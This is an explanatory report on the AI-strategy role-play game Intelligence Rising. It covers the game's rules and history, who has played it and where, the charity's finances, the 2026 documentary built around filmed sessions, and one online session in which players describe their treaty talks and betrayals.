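# Who has played Intelligence Rising, and what the sessions have achieved

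## What is Intelligence Rising, and what happens in a session?

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about states and technology companies competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Small teams play, for example, the US government, the Chinese government and two large technology firms. Over several hours they allocate researchers, bargain, spy and draft treaties, while a facilitator decides and narrates the results of their moves. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed the game with collaborators outside academia, and a small British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR), has run it since 2022. The game is a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. It descends from the war games that armies have used to teach strategy since the late eighteenth century.

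### From a free-form exercise to a charity

The game began in July 2017 as a much looser role-play about AI strategy. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried it out with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It had three players and "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game. Avin kept working on the idea for the next two years with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who now teaches business analytics at Wichita State.

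*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes this early form, which had by then been played at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, from presidents to advocacy groups, and could attempt any action. To keep play from becoming timid or absurd, they had a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. One Cambridge session ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and China about to found a small city on Mars. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the source.

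So much freedom made it hard to find patterns across sessions, and outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. So in late summer 2019 a larger group spent five days at the Oxford institute turning the exercise into a structured tabletop game. A second design sprint followed in February 2020. After the pandemic began, the team was testing an online version by April, and in-person play resumed in 2022. These dates come from the fullest account of the game, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues' *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), in which three facilitators look back on 43 sessions.

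TSR registered as a charity on 7 November 2022 to take over the project from CSER and eight outside collaborators. The nine original contributors signed over their intellectual property, and Avin became chair of the trustees. The charity has been funded mostly by donations. Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) lists £222,940 in donations over its first 18 months, about two thirds of it tied to the film, and £8,745 from charitable activities. Income for the year to April 2025 was £306,497, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*. Intelligence Rising remains TSR's main work but is not its only game. SXSW London's conference listing, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, announces a TSR session with Google DeepMind and a British research agency on a role-play about AI in science.

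### A session, step by step

A session typically has four teams, two playing states and two playing companies. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the makers' introductory slides for players, lists these as the United States, China, Tencent and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as company roles, with Google or another firm added when there are more players. Most teams have two or three members and most sessions have eight to twelve players, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues have run the game for groups as small as four and, at conferences, as large as 60. A session takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make the game shorter had not worked.

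A session usually has four to six rounds of about half an hour each. Each round represents two years, so a session covers roughly a decade.

Each team begins a round by settling on a strategy in private and negotiating with the others. It then commits to its moves without knowing what the other teams have chosen, so promises made during the negotiation aren't binding. The facilitator resolves everyone's moves together.

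Each round, a team gets two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. The limit is deliberately low, so a government that uses both actions on a trade dispute has no attention left for AI. Under the rules in the slides, at least one action must be public, but the team can reveal the other to the facilitator alone.

The team also assigns its researchers (its "AI talent") to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances require others first. Successful projects unlock cards that affect play. On the sample cards, a general language model attracts one more unit of talent, a text-continuation product adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power.

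The game tracks four resources as numbers. Teams use soft power to shape public opinion, attract talent and pass laws, and cyber power to hack and to defend against hacking. Hard power is military force, and the budget pays for hiring and for building up the other three resources.

The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide whether an action works, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice have a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of at least one success. The slides do not specify how many dice an action earns or how many successes it needs.

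A team can win by holding a three-point lead in any of the four resources for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing radically transformative AI, the game's name for the most advanced AI on its technology tree. This is either AGI, which here means a single system pursuing its own goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of more specialised systems. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team completes either technology without enough safety work. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together, so players who want to cooperate each still have a reason to break away.

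When the scenario ends, the facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players discuss how their roles fared, what surprised them and which rulings they dispute. Avin and colleagues also use the debrief to caution players that the game assumes fairly rapid technical progress, partly because that makes for better drama and partly because nobody can convincingly role-play the politics of 2100.

Not all of these rules are equally old. The four teams, the simultaneous choices, the two policy actions, the four resources and the option of secrecy date from the first tabletop version. The redesign that led to the online version changed other parts:

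| | First tabletop version (2019) | Online version (from 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Around a table | Google Slides and the chat platform Discord |
| Technology tree | Many branching technologies | Two lanes of rising levels: language and world-modelling, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) |
| Ending | No formal victory conditions | Team victories and collective losses |
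| Harm from AI | One score for "world chaos" | Predefined "concerns" that players can try to mitigate |

Avin and colleagues had noticed that players faced with too many research options picked at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. The simpler tree addressed this problem. The facilitators kept the online version's rules when they went back to meeting in person, with players looking up the game materials on laptops and phones. CSER counts five versions in all, including an educational board game and two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

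### How much depends on the facilitator

The following turn is an invented illustration, not a record of any session.

The year is 2029. The US team publicly proposes a treaty that would send inspectors into every large data centre, and secretly uses cyber power to strengthen Alphabet's defences. China publicly welcomes the treaty but secretly tries to steal Alphabet's newest model, and the facilitator grants it three dice. Alphabet publicly pledges to put safety first, privately lobbies Washington for an exemption from inspections, and assigns all its researchers to the next level of the tree. Tencent uses both its actions to hire.

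The three dice for the theft come up 2, 4 and 5, which is one success. The facilitator has to decide whether China now holds the whole model or a fragment that its engineers cannot use, and whether the American defences blocked the theft, exposed it or made no difference. If the thieves get everything and nobody notices, China draws level with Alphabet and the treaty talks carry on, but one team knows they are a sham. If the Americans catch the intrusion, the treaty is probably dead, the facilitator takes a point off global stability, and the players spend the next half hour on retaliation. Players would leave with quite different ideas about whether AI treaties can hold, depending on how the facilitator interpreted the same roll.

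Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed over such matters as how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. The ruling on safety can determine whether one team wins or everybody loses. The three facilitators hold doctorates in history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, but they also have to rule on the spot on diplomacy between great powers. They regularly compared notes, which presumably made sessions more alike but also means that their reports of the same pattern are not independent evidence.

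Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. When governments fall behind in a session, then, this is partly a result of the rules. How players respond is more informative, though the facilitator's rulings also affect which responses succeed.

The largest recent change to the rules is the "policy tree", which the team introduced in 2023 to reflect the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. The name suggests that it lays out governance measures for players, as the technology tree does for research projects. If so, governments no longer have to invent every regulation themselves, and the game may depend less on whether the players or the facilitator know the policy literature. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded sessions with the policy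 tree from their analysis, so their findings are about the older rules and may not apply to the game as TSR runs it now.

### Online and in-person play

The same facilitators saw differences between online and in-person sessions, but they did not think these had directly affected the stories that emerged, and they analysed the two kinds together. Players were often more engaged and inventive in person, because arguing with teammates across a table produced ideas that video calls seldom did. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people online "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something".

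The facilitators also found it harder to keep track of the state of the world online, with several video chats running in parallel and players messaging each other privately. That seems a bigger handicap than a few distracted players, because one person's understanding of events decides what happens in the game. All of this is the facilitators' impression, and they report no measurements to support it.

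### What the charity wants to achieve

TSR's legal purpose is to educate the public, "particularly current and future decision makers", about the impact and governance of transformative technologies, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*. The trustees' annual report describes workshops for decision-makers in governments, technology firms and other relevant groups. The workshops stress that the harm from poorly governed AI "could be catastrophic to human life and society". The trustees hope that in the long run decision-makers will be equipped to make good decisions, awareness of the risks will rise, and specialists in AI governance will learn from sessions with influential people.

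Some of these aims are easier to check than others. Surveying players before and after a session can show whether they have become more aware of a risk. It is far harder to show that an afternoon's role-play led an official to make a better decision later, and doing so would first require some agreement on which decisions were good.

The game's emphasis has also shifted over the years. In 2020 Avin and colleagues gave it two purposes, training people who work on AI or AI policy and exploring possible futures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still include exploration, but they add raising awareness of catastrophic risks and of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. CSER's first aim is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. This is as much about persuading players as teaching them, and a session that left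 them more worried would meet this aim whether or not it gave them good reason to worry.

There is some evidence that role-play helps people think about conflict. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another party's position. People who took on the roles and interacted with each other did much better. Those researchers could compare the role-players' choices with what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet do that for a race to radically transformative AI. The finding therefore supports the method in general more than the lessons of any particular session.

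## Who has played it, and where?

Most known players of Intelligence Rising are students, trainees, researchers and think tank staff, many of whom were already working on AI or preparing to. About half of the documented sessions took place in Britain. AI companies have held at least four sessions and insurers at least two. TSR says its clients also include government teams, but doesn't name them. The most detailed evidence is the facilitators' study of 43 sessions from September 2020 to July 2024. The numbers for other years are much rougher.

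### Test players

Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 on 30-odd early events with between 3 and 70 participants each, so the total could be anywhere from roughly 90 to 2,100 players. The paper doesn't list hosts or dates. Most events used the free-form role-play, so these players were mainly helping to test a method, and few saw anything like the present game.

The players had varied backgrounds and differed in how much they knew about AI and geopolitics. For some events, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to find out which strategic questions interested them and to develop a role. These meetings are practical for a small group but would be difficult to arrange for 70 people.

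Anyone could volunteer. Readers of the 2020 paper could register their interest on an online form, and the project's old website, from its years at CSER, had a call for test players that listed some knowledge of AI, international relations or role-playing games as helpful. But the paper appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference on AI and ethics, so its readers were probably already interested in the subject.

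Avin and colleagues found that most people had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but knew much less about the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab. Everyone got more out of the game when players arrived with some knowledge of AI and of how decisions about it are made. The designers therefore wanted informed players, and the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that they were chosen for "a unique background in the development or regulation of AI technologies". This presumably overstated the experience of some of the student groups that later played.

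### The 43 sessions

Between September 2020 and July 2024 Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran slightly less than one session a month. They sort the sessions by the kind of group that arranged them:

| Type of client or event | Sessions |
|---|---|
| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
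| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |
| **Total** | **43** |

Courses, student groups and academic groups make up 22 of the 43. The labels describe groups, not individual players, so a civil servant who played as part of a university course would count under the course.

The study's appendix lists dates and types of client but doesn't name the universities. CSER mentions successive cohorts of AI PhD students, which implies that at least one doctoral programme used the game more than once. Technology Strategy Roleplay describes an experiment with an unnamed academic partner, in which one game ran over three meetings and ended with a seminar. That would suit a university timetable better than a single session of four or five hours.

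Insurers are the least expected clients. They are not on TSR's list of its main kinds of client, which are technology professionals, government teams, think tanks and NGOs, students and young professionals, and people at conferences and other events. But insurers have an obvious interest in the game's subject, because their business depends on estimating the cost of disasters.

Twenty-one of the sessions took place in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The remaining eight were fully remote. The locations probably have a lot to do with where the facilitators live. Avin, who works in Cambridge, facilitated 20 sessions, Fox, who has worked in Oxford and London, facilitated 19, and Gruetzemacher, who is in Kansas, facilitated 15. They ran some of these jointly. No session took place in China, although half the teams in a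 standard game play the Chinese government or a Chinese company. In most sessions, people in Europe and America were probably guessing what the Chinese government would do.

The players generally knew more about AI than the public does. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields, and 14 more sessions included at least a couple of people working or training in those fields. At most four sessions had no such players.

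The facilitators see this as an advantage, because informed players make more realistic moves. It also means that the 43 sessions provide little evidence of how the game works for people new to AI, such as a minister newly responsible for technology.

### How players are recruited

The facilitators found most groups by word of mouth. They acknowledge that this kept the players clustered geographically, and socially around people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. New facilitators have also come through existing facilitators' professional networks.

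The clustering is clearest in the five conference sessions, which all took place at effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it treats the dangers of advanced AI as one of its main causes. The facilitators note that people in this community are generally very aware of AI risks and that many work on them directly.

Conference sessions were also much bigger, with 20 to 60 players each, against a usual 8 to 12 elsewhere. If a typical conference session had 40 players and a typical session elsewhere had 10, the five conferences, which make up only about an eighth of the 43 sessions, account for about a third of the players. Counting sessions therefore understates how much of the game's audience has come from one movement.

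Some of the early funding also came from the effective altruism movement. Avin and colleagues acknowledge a grant to Avin from the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Part of the project's funding from that source later went to TSR.

Local groups have also played. In *agi development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a player recalls a session with members of EA Delft, an effective altruism group in the Netherlands, and of two other groups, THEA and PISE. The Netherlands is not among the countries in the facilitators' study, so this session was either online or not one of the 43. The player then wrote up a version for others to run, for 8 to 20 players, with the "AI Alignment Community" as an extra team. Nobody can count home-made versions like this one, but they could spread the idea well beyond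 TSR's clients.

These players can still be a useful audience, since someone who has worried about AI for years may never have had to consider what a defence secretary would do about it. But one of the game's aims is to make the risks feel more plausible, which makes less sense at a conference full of people who already find them plausible.

### AI companies

The four AI company sessions took place in May 2021, September 2021, April 2022 and May 2023. The first three came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the race that the game depicts became major news. At the usual group size, the four sessions would have involved some 30 to 50 people. Whether they were research directors or new recruits would matter a great deal, but the sessions are labelled only "AI company".

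CSER says the game has been used "at leading AI laboratories", a somewhat stronger claim that may well refer to some of the same sessions. It doesn't name the laboratories, and the four sessions may not have been at four different companies.

Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with a documented connection to TSR, but the connection concerns another game. *Science 2030*, a Google DeepMind essay by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, including Avin, describes the company's wish to build a game about AI's effects on science and society, modelled on Intelligence Rising. SXSW London scheduled a 40-minute event for 2 June 2026 to present the resulting game, Science 2030, and lead the audience in looking for early signs of change. The speakers were to come from Google DeepMind, TSR and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research. People at Google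 DeepMind thought well enough of TSR's approach to adopt it, but this does not establish that the company's staff have played Intelligence Rising, and the SXSW event was not a session of it.

### Why the totals do not add up

In its annual report, Technology Strategy Roleplay lists 19 recorded sessions and about 152 participants between its registration in November 2022 and 5 April 2024. They came from 11 clients "in the US and EU", which seems to include the UK. Elsewhere, the report gives the number of games as "20+" for that period and about 50 overall.

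TSR estimated the figure of 152 players by multiplying its 19 recorded sessions by an assumed average of eight players per session. It calls that average conservative, since groups ranged from 4 to 18.

It is tempting to add the various counts together, but they overlap:

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 events | 2017 to about 2019 | Mostly free-form role-play |
| 43 sessions | September 2020 to July 2024 | Sessions run by three facilitators, without the policy tree |
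| 19 recorded sessions, "20+" in all | November 2022 to April 2024 | Sessions under TSR |
| About 50 games | Up to April 2024 | TSR's overall total |
| More than 250 participants | Up to 2025 or later | Players, according to Brammer and colleagues |

TSR's reporting period falls entirely within the period covered by the facilitators' study. A session that Fox ran in early 2023 under the older rules should appear in both counts. A session that used the policy tree, a later addition to the rules, or that somebody else ran would appear only in TSR's count. TSR had at least eight facilitators by April 2024, four of them still in training. The new facilitators also held local practice games, some to try out the game in other languages, and TSR does not specify whether these are among the 20.

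The overall total of about 50 must leave out most of the early role-plays, because the early events and the 43 later sessions add up to more than 70, even allowing for the few sessions after April 2024. TSR may have started counting in 2019, when the first tabletop version appeared. That would be reasonable, since the earlier exercise was a very different game.

The number of players is just as uncertain. Brammer and colleagues put it at more than 250, "from governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond". Their essay mentions the *AI 2027* scenario, so it dates from 2025 at the earliest, when 250 should have been well out of date. Fifty games with eight players each would make 400. The facilitators' study leads to a similar total of 404, from 38 ordinary sessions with eight players each and five conference sessions with 20 each. Perhaps the essay counts only players since TSR's registration,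 in which case the 152 estimated by April 2024 would have grown by about a hundred. "More than 250" is likely true either way, but it doesn't show how much the game has grown.

Several hundred people had therefore plausibly played the structured game by mid-2024. The records are too patchy for a much more precise estimate, since the facilitators filled in their documentation form for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

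### Who pays

If the appendix to the facilitators' study is right, clients paid for 22 of the 43 sessions. The other 21 were free, 17 for existing groups and four at conferences. The appendix lists one conference session as paid, although the main text describes all five as unpaid. That session explains why the study's split of the 38 sessions outside conferences, 22 paid and 17 free, adds up to 39.

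About half the sessions brought in a fee, but the fees were small. Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR) earned £8,745 from its charitable activities up to April 2024, which was less than 4% of its income, or about 11% without the donations for the film. That averages about £460 for each of the 19 recorded sessions, though some clients paid nothing and others must have paid more. TSR records that one individual gave £50,000 in March 2023, nearly six times what all the clients paid together.

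In effect, donors were paying for most of the work of running the game. That is normal for an educational charity, and TSR lists financial self-sufficiency among its future plans. But a long list of clients would not be strong evidence of demand, because an organisation risks little by accepting a free or very cheap workshop.

TSR's finances have since improved. In the year to April 2025 it took in about £306,000, some £86,000 more than it spent, according to the Charity Commission. The register entry does not separate fees from donations, so the higher income could come from more sessions, more expensive sessions or another large donation.

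### Have governments played it?

Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR) lists "Government AI policy teams" and government technology foresight teams among its clients up to 2024, and includes government among the participants in about 20 games. In their essay, Brammer and colleagues list governments first among the participants. Avin co-wrote that essay and signed TSR's annual report, so the two sources are not independent.

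The facilitators' study does not support the claim. None of its 43 sessions is labelled as a government session, though one would expect at least one in four years of sessions run by the game's three most experienced facilitators.

Both accounts could be accurate. The study leaves out sessions that used the policy tree, a set of ready-made governance measures that might appeal to government teams in particular. Other facilitators may have run the government sessions. Three sessions are labelled only "other", and some of these could have been for a government client. Officials could also have played as individuals on a training course or with a think tank. That would justify saying that people from government have played, but it would not make a government team a client.

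TSR could settle the matter by naming a department, but its annual report does not name one, possibly because a ministry may not want to publicise that its staff role-played the Chinese leadership. The report also names no civil service training programme. It does not mention any session at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in the middle of the period the report covers and within easy reach of most of TSR's facilitators.

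The Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists "N/A" for TSR's income from government contracts and government grants, both for the period to April 2024 and for the following year. This is consistent with TSR having had no such income, but a department could still have played for free or paid a workshop fee that TSR recorded under charitable activities.

In March 2025, Gruetzemacher, one of the game's makers, told Axios that he would like to get the game in front of people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to help them see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. He presented this as a national security concern that "doesn't have anything to do with DEI", the diversity programmes that the administration was abolishing. Axios did not report any past or planned sessions with the administration.

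## What were the filmed games with generals, officials and technologists?

The most prominent players of Intelligence Rising were filmed playing it. TSR planned three sessions, which it calls high-stakes games, with an AI consultancy it doesn't name. It also helped pay for a documentary about them. The film, also called Intelligence Rising, premiered in March 2026. Its cast includes two generals, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The festivals that showed it have told the public much more about the players' eminence than about their decisions.

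### Three games and a film

Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR) said in its annual report, which Avin signed on 14 June 2024, that it had run two of the games and scheduled the third and last for July. The project aimed to bring together people from industry, government and civil society, and to support a "mass-outreach" educational product. TSR tentatively expected a publication by the end of 2024. This was presumably the film, in which case it came out more than a year late. Publicity for the film mentions only one game, so it is unclear whether the third took place and which of them appear in the film.

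TSR pledged up to £200,000 to the film's production company, Nice Light Ltd, and paid £150,000 in October 2023. The other £50,000 depended on a review of the project's needs and on Nice Light reaching updated milestones. Three philanthropic organisations, also unnamed, had given money specifically for the film, so the charity couldn't have spent it on ordinary sessions. The £150,000 made up almost four fifths of the £192,548 that TSR spent in its first 18 months, leaving about £43,000 for everything else. The Charity Commission lists spending of about £220,000 for the following year but doesn't break it down, so it's unclear whether Nice Light received the other £50,000.

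The director, Elena Andreicheva, is an Oscar winner and this is her first feature, according to the British Council's catalogue of British films. DokFest München, Munich's documentary festival, says in its programme that she studied physics and science communication in London and once shared a lab with the film's main character, Marc Warner, who co-founded the British AI company Faculty. Some of the budget came through the charity that owns the game. These ties don't make the film inaccurate, but it is closer to a project by the game's supporters than to independent reporting.

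Warner has spent years developing AI and now wonders whether that was a good idea, according to CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen festival that hosted the premiere. Warner has just become a father and wants world leaders to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Between scenes of the game, the film explores the nature of intelligence and shows Warner looking after the baby, according to the Belgian festival Docville. The full version lasts about 75 minutes. The sales agent, Autlook Filmsales, also offers a 55-minute cut, a common length for television.

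### Who played

The fullest cast list is SXSW London's, which has eight names but doesn't distinguish players from interviewees. What is known about each person's part in the game varies a lot:

| Name | Background | Part in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Warner | Co-founder of Faculty | Brought the players together |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Historian and author | Player |
| Stanley McChrystal | Retired US general, once commander in Afghanistan | Probably a player |
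| Patrick Sanders | Head of the British Army until June 2024 | Probably a player |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of CSER | Unclear |
| Pippa Malmgren | Economist, former adviser to President George W. Bush | Unclear |
| Patricia Geli | Listed by name only | Unclear |
| Lucy Lim | Listed by name only | Unclear |

The evidence of having played is strongest for Harari, whom CPH:DOX names as a participant in the war game. The only direct statement about McChrystal is on a minor website, Oktay Colakoglu's film listings, which says Warner invites both him and Harari to play. But Docville writes that "generals, ambassadors, and philosophers" play the game, and McChrystal and Sanders are the only generals in the cast list, so both probably played if Docville is right. Tallinn, Malmgren, Geli and Lim could have been players, advisers or interviewees.

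None of the festivals says what role anyone played. McChrystal, a retired American commander, might have played an American president, a Chinese general or a version of himself, and each role would have tested him very differently.

CPH:DOX also promises "leaders from the EU, China and the US", which probably means prominent people from those places rather than people who govern them. Of those on the cast list, McChrystal left the US Army in 2010, and Malmgren worked in the White House in the early 2000s. The ambassadors are unnamed and may be serving or retired. CPH:DOX goes on to describe the players as representatives of the tech industry, the military and the humanities who are also citizens of rival states.

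Sanders comes closest to being an exception. He stepped down as head of the British Army in mid-June 2024, between the second game and the planned date of the third, so he was still army chief if he played in either of the first two games and newly retired if he played in the third. He is now a Conservative peer who advises the party on defence, according to *How do wars change when AI takes over?*, an episode of The General & The Journalist, the podcast he co-hosts. One general's presence would not make this a government session, since no government is known to have arranged the games or sent a team.

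### What happened in the game

The filmed game looks about ten years ahead, as an ordinary session does. DokFest München lists pandemics, drone warfare, mass unemployment and the rise of AGI among the game's subjects, and the Berlin festival Doxumentale mentions autonomous weapons and the social effects of automation. According to Docville, the technology starts to outgrow the players' ability to control it as the scenario goes on.

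The only account of how the players behaved is a review by the critic Elena Rubashevska (2026), *"Intelligence Rising": Impending AI Doom at CPH:DOX*, in the Spanish culture magazine *el Hype*. Rubashevska found that the European players tended to express "deep concern" without doing much, while the Americans proclaimed their commitment to democracy and equality but created conditions that made corporations richer and more powerful. The review treats the United States, the European Union, Britain and China as actors in the simulation, so the high-stakes games seem to have had more governments than a standard session and may also have had different rules.

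Rubashevska thought this behaviour resembled real politics. The resemblance could mean that the game is realistic, or that the players were acting out what people already expect of Brussels and Washington. The rules may also have made hesitation look worse, since the standard game is designed to penalise governments that act late.

CPH:DOX presents the players' main choice as whether to treat AI as a zero-sum contest or to work together. What they chose is not public. Neither the festivals nor Rubashevska reveals whether the players signed a treaty, went to war or lost control of an AI system. SXSW London describes the result as both a stark warning and a reminder of "human autonomy and empathy", but this doesn't show how the games ended.

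### Who designed it?

SXSW London says the wargame was "designed by Marc Warner". The British Council uses the same words, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim. Docville describes Warner as developing the game, and the Bulgarian festival page Documental says he plans to develop it. None of the four mentions TSR.

Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR) gives a different account in its report, which refers to the charity's "involvement in designing and adjudicating the games" and describes the planned film as based on the objectives and methods of TSR's own approach. Adjudicating is the facilitator's job, and it strongly shapes the story. Avin and others had been developing the underlying game since 2017, so Warner certainly did not invent it.

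The two accounts can be partly reconciled if Warner had the idea for the filmed event and worked on its scenario, while TSR supplied the method, helped to adapt it and ruled on the players' moves. Where the accounts conflict, TSR's is more credible, because the charity wrote it for its regulator within months of the games and claimed only a share of the design. The festivals were summarising a film in a paragraph about two years later, and the story of a worried father is simpler if he also invented the game. But TSR has its own interest in the matter, as its report mentions an application to register "Intelligence Rising" as a UK trademark, so it clearly regarded the name as its property.

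The credits listed by SXSW London and Autlook Filmsales include a production designer but no game designer, so they don't settle the question. The film's end credits may be fuller.

We can infer that the unnamed consultancy is very probably Faculty. TSR partnered with a "leading AI consultancy" on a series of games linked to a Nice Light documentary, and Nice Light then made a documentary about a game convened by the co-founder of an AI company. It would be odd if these were two different firms. However, TSR's report at one point mentions a partnership with an AI consultancy "and think tank", which may be a generous description of one organisation or may refer to a second, unidentified partner.

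### What the film is worth as evidence

The warmest praise comes from CPH:DOX, which calls the film "immensely fascinating, eye-opening and thought-provoking", but this counts for little as criticism because a festival needs to sell tickets. Rubashevska found the idea of the war game intriguing but was disappointed by the film. In Rubashevska's view, the shimmering lights, robotic guidance and ominous music leave viewers little room to follow the arguments, Warner's family story is underdeveloped, and anyone who follows debates about AI even casually would learn little.

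The most serious objection in the review is that the players always knew they were on camera. Rubashevska compares them to particles that behave differently when measured, but a simpler explanation is that they have reputations to protect. At the end of a standard session, only a handful of people learn what each team did in secret, whereas the film shows it to the public. A former general may be reluctant to be seen launching a cyberattack on an ally, even in a game, and someone else may make a bolder speech than they would in private. Without an unfilmed game with the same players, nobody can tell how much the cameras affected their behaviour.

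Because the film is edited, viewers also can't judge from it how often conflict broke out. If a high-stakes game lasted four or five hours, like an ordinary session, one game would produce three or four times as much footage as the whole film can hold, and three games would triple that. The film also has to fit in Warner's home life. A director will reasonably keep the quarrels and cut long stretches of agreement.

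The choice of players also makes the games a poor basis for predicting what a cabinet would do in a crisis. Warner wanted leaders to take AI risk more seriously and invited people who were willing to spend hours discussing it for a documentary. Tallinn had helped found the Cambridge centre where the game began, and Harari had been warning about AI in public for years. Rubashevska found the gathering "overwhelmingly Western and male-dominated", with senior figures surrounded by younger assistants who nodded constantly.

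Unlike most of TSR's students and trainees, McChrystal and Sanders know from experience how orders travel down a chain of command and how bad the information coming back up can be. Their moves might well be more realistic than a doctoral student's guess at what a general would do. Players from China, if there were any, would also have spared the others from guessing at Beijing's intentions. But to learn much from their play, researchers would need to know the teams, the moves and the facilitator's rulings, and a written log of the games would help them more than the film does.

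Rubashevska also warns that documentaries about AI can be outdated by the time they reach an audience. The dates in TSR's report support this. Even the third game, if it took place on schedule, was 20 months old when the film premiered, and the first two were older.

### Screenings and wargames for governments

The filmmakers want the film to lead to more games. They are raising money through Creative Visions, an American non-profit. In their appeal, *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, they ask donors to fund "the wargames our leaders can't afford to miss". They plan to show the film to selected decision-makers and run wargames in the United States and elsewhere. Some screenings would include short "wargame tasters" for the general public. They also say everyone would sleep better if every government had played a version of the game.

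Some claims in the appeal are overstated. It describes the film as the first time that "the world's most senior technologists, military strategists, and policymakers" had wargamed AI escalation together. The known cast is distinguished, but most of the policymakers in it are former ones, and nobody in it is known to have been running a leading AI developer. The appeal also says that the film "is not a warning about AI" but a rehearsal, whereas SXSW London recommended it to audiences as a stark warning.

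The openly political campaign aims to "motivate governments to act" through screenings, but Creative Visions doesn't specify what governments should do or who would run the wargames. A programme for governments around the world would need many more facilitators than TSR had in 2024, or a version of the game that depends less on them.

The film has been shown widely. After Copenhagen it had four screenings in Munich in May 2026, two at SXSW London on 2 and 4 June, and others in Belgium, Berlin, Romania and Bulgaria. A few of these came with a discussion. The Romanian festival TIFF paired the film with a debate on the future of AI, and Documental scheduled a question-and-answer session after the screening on 3 October, in partnership with the British Council. The London slots were about half an hour longer than the film, which would leave time for some questions but hardly for a game.

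The festivals' programmes don't list a wargame at any of these events. By December 2026 the campaign had not publicly named a government that had played one, or a date for a government to do so.

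## What do players learn, and has the game influenced policy?

Some players say Intelligence Rising changed how they think about a race to build advanced AI. The game's makers have surveyed players before and after sessions but don't seem to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell how common such changes are or how long they last. TSR doesn't claim credit for any law or government strategy. The clearest influence on an organisation is at Google DeepMind, which modelled another game on Intelligence Rising.

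### A session that the players wrote up

Far more is publicly known about one ordinary online session than about the filmed games with generals, because the facilitator and several players published their recollections of it. Five people played, two as the United States and one each as China, Tencent and Alphabet. The players call the facilitator Ross, so he was presumably Ross Gruetzemacher.

The US team spent six game years negotiating a treaty called the "Singapore Agreement", after the voice channel where most of the talks took place. Under the treaty, the US would stop Alphabet from making its AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would share their safety research. The US team expected this to stop the race, but then realised that companies nobody was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on.

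China, meanwhile, was secretly building up its cyber power. A draft of the treaty required China to give up a point of that power and promise not to hack. The China player left this line out of the next draft, and the American negotiator, short of time, signed without noticing. When China came close to winning outright through cyber power, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead.

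China responded with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California. Alphabet had one unit of talent left, and its roll for AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber forces were too widely dispersed for this to stop them. China then developed comprehensive AI services safely and used them to establish communist rule over the world.

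When Alphabet broke the agreement, the US team had already used both its actions for the turn, and one of its players spent the remaining two minutes in frustration. The player wrote that they had never before had a "visceral appreciation" of how mistakes like this could end in disaster. They were also unnerved by how readily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning.

The China player drew a more cynical lesson, that a government that makes token gestures of goodwill while secretly building power can beat one that is open about its good intentions. But the player also doubted that they had played China realistically, because they thought real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home.

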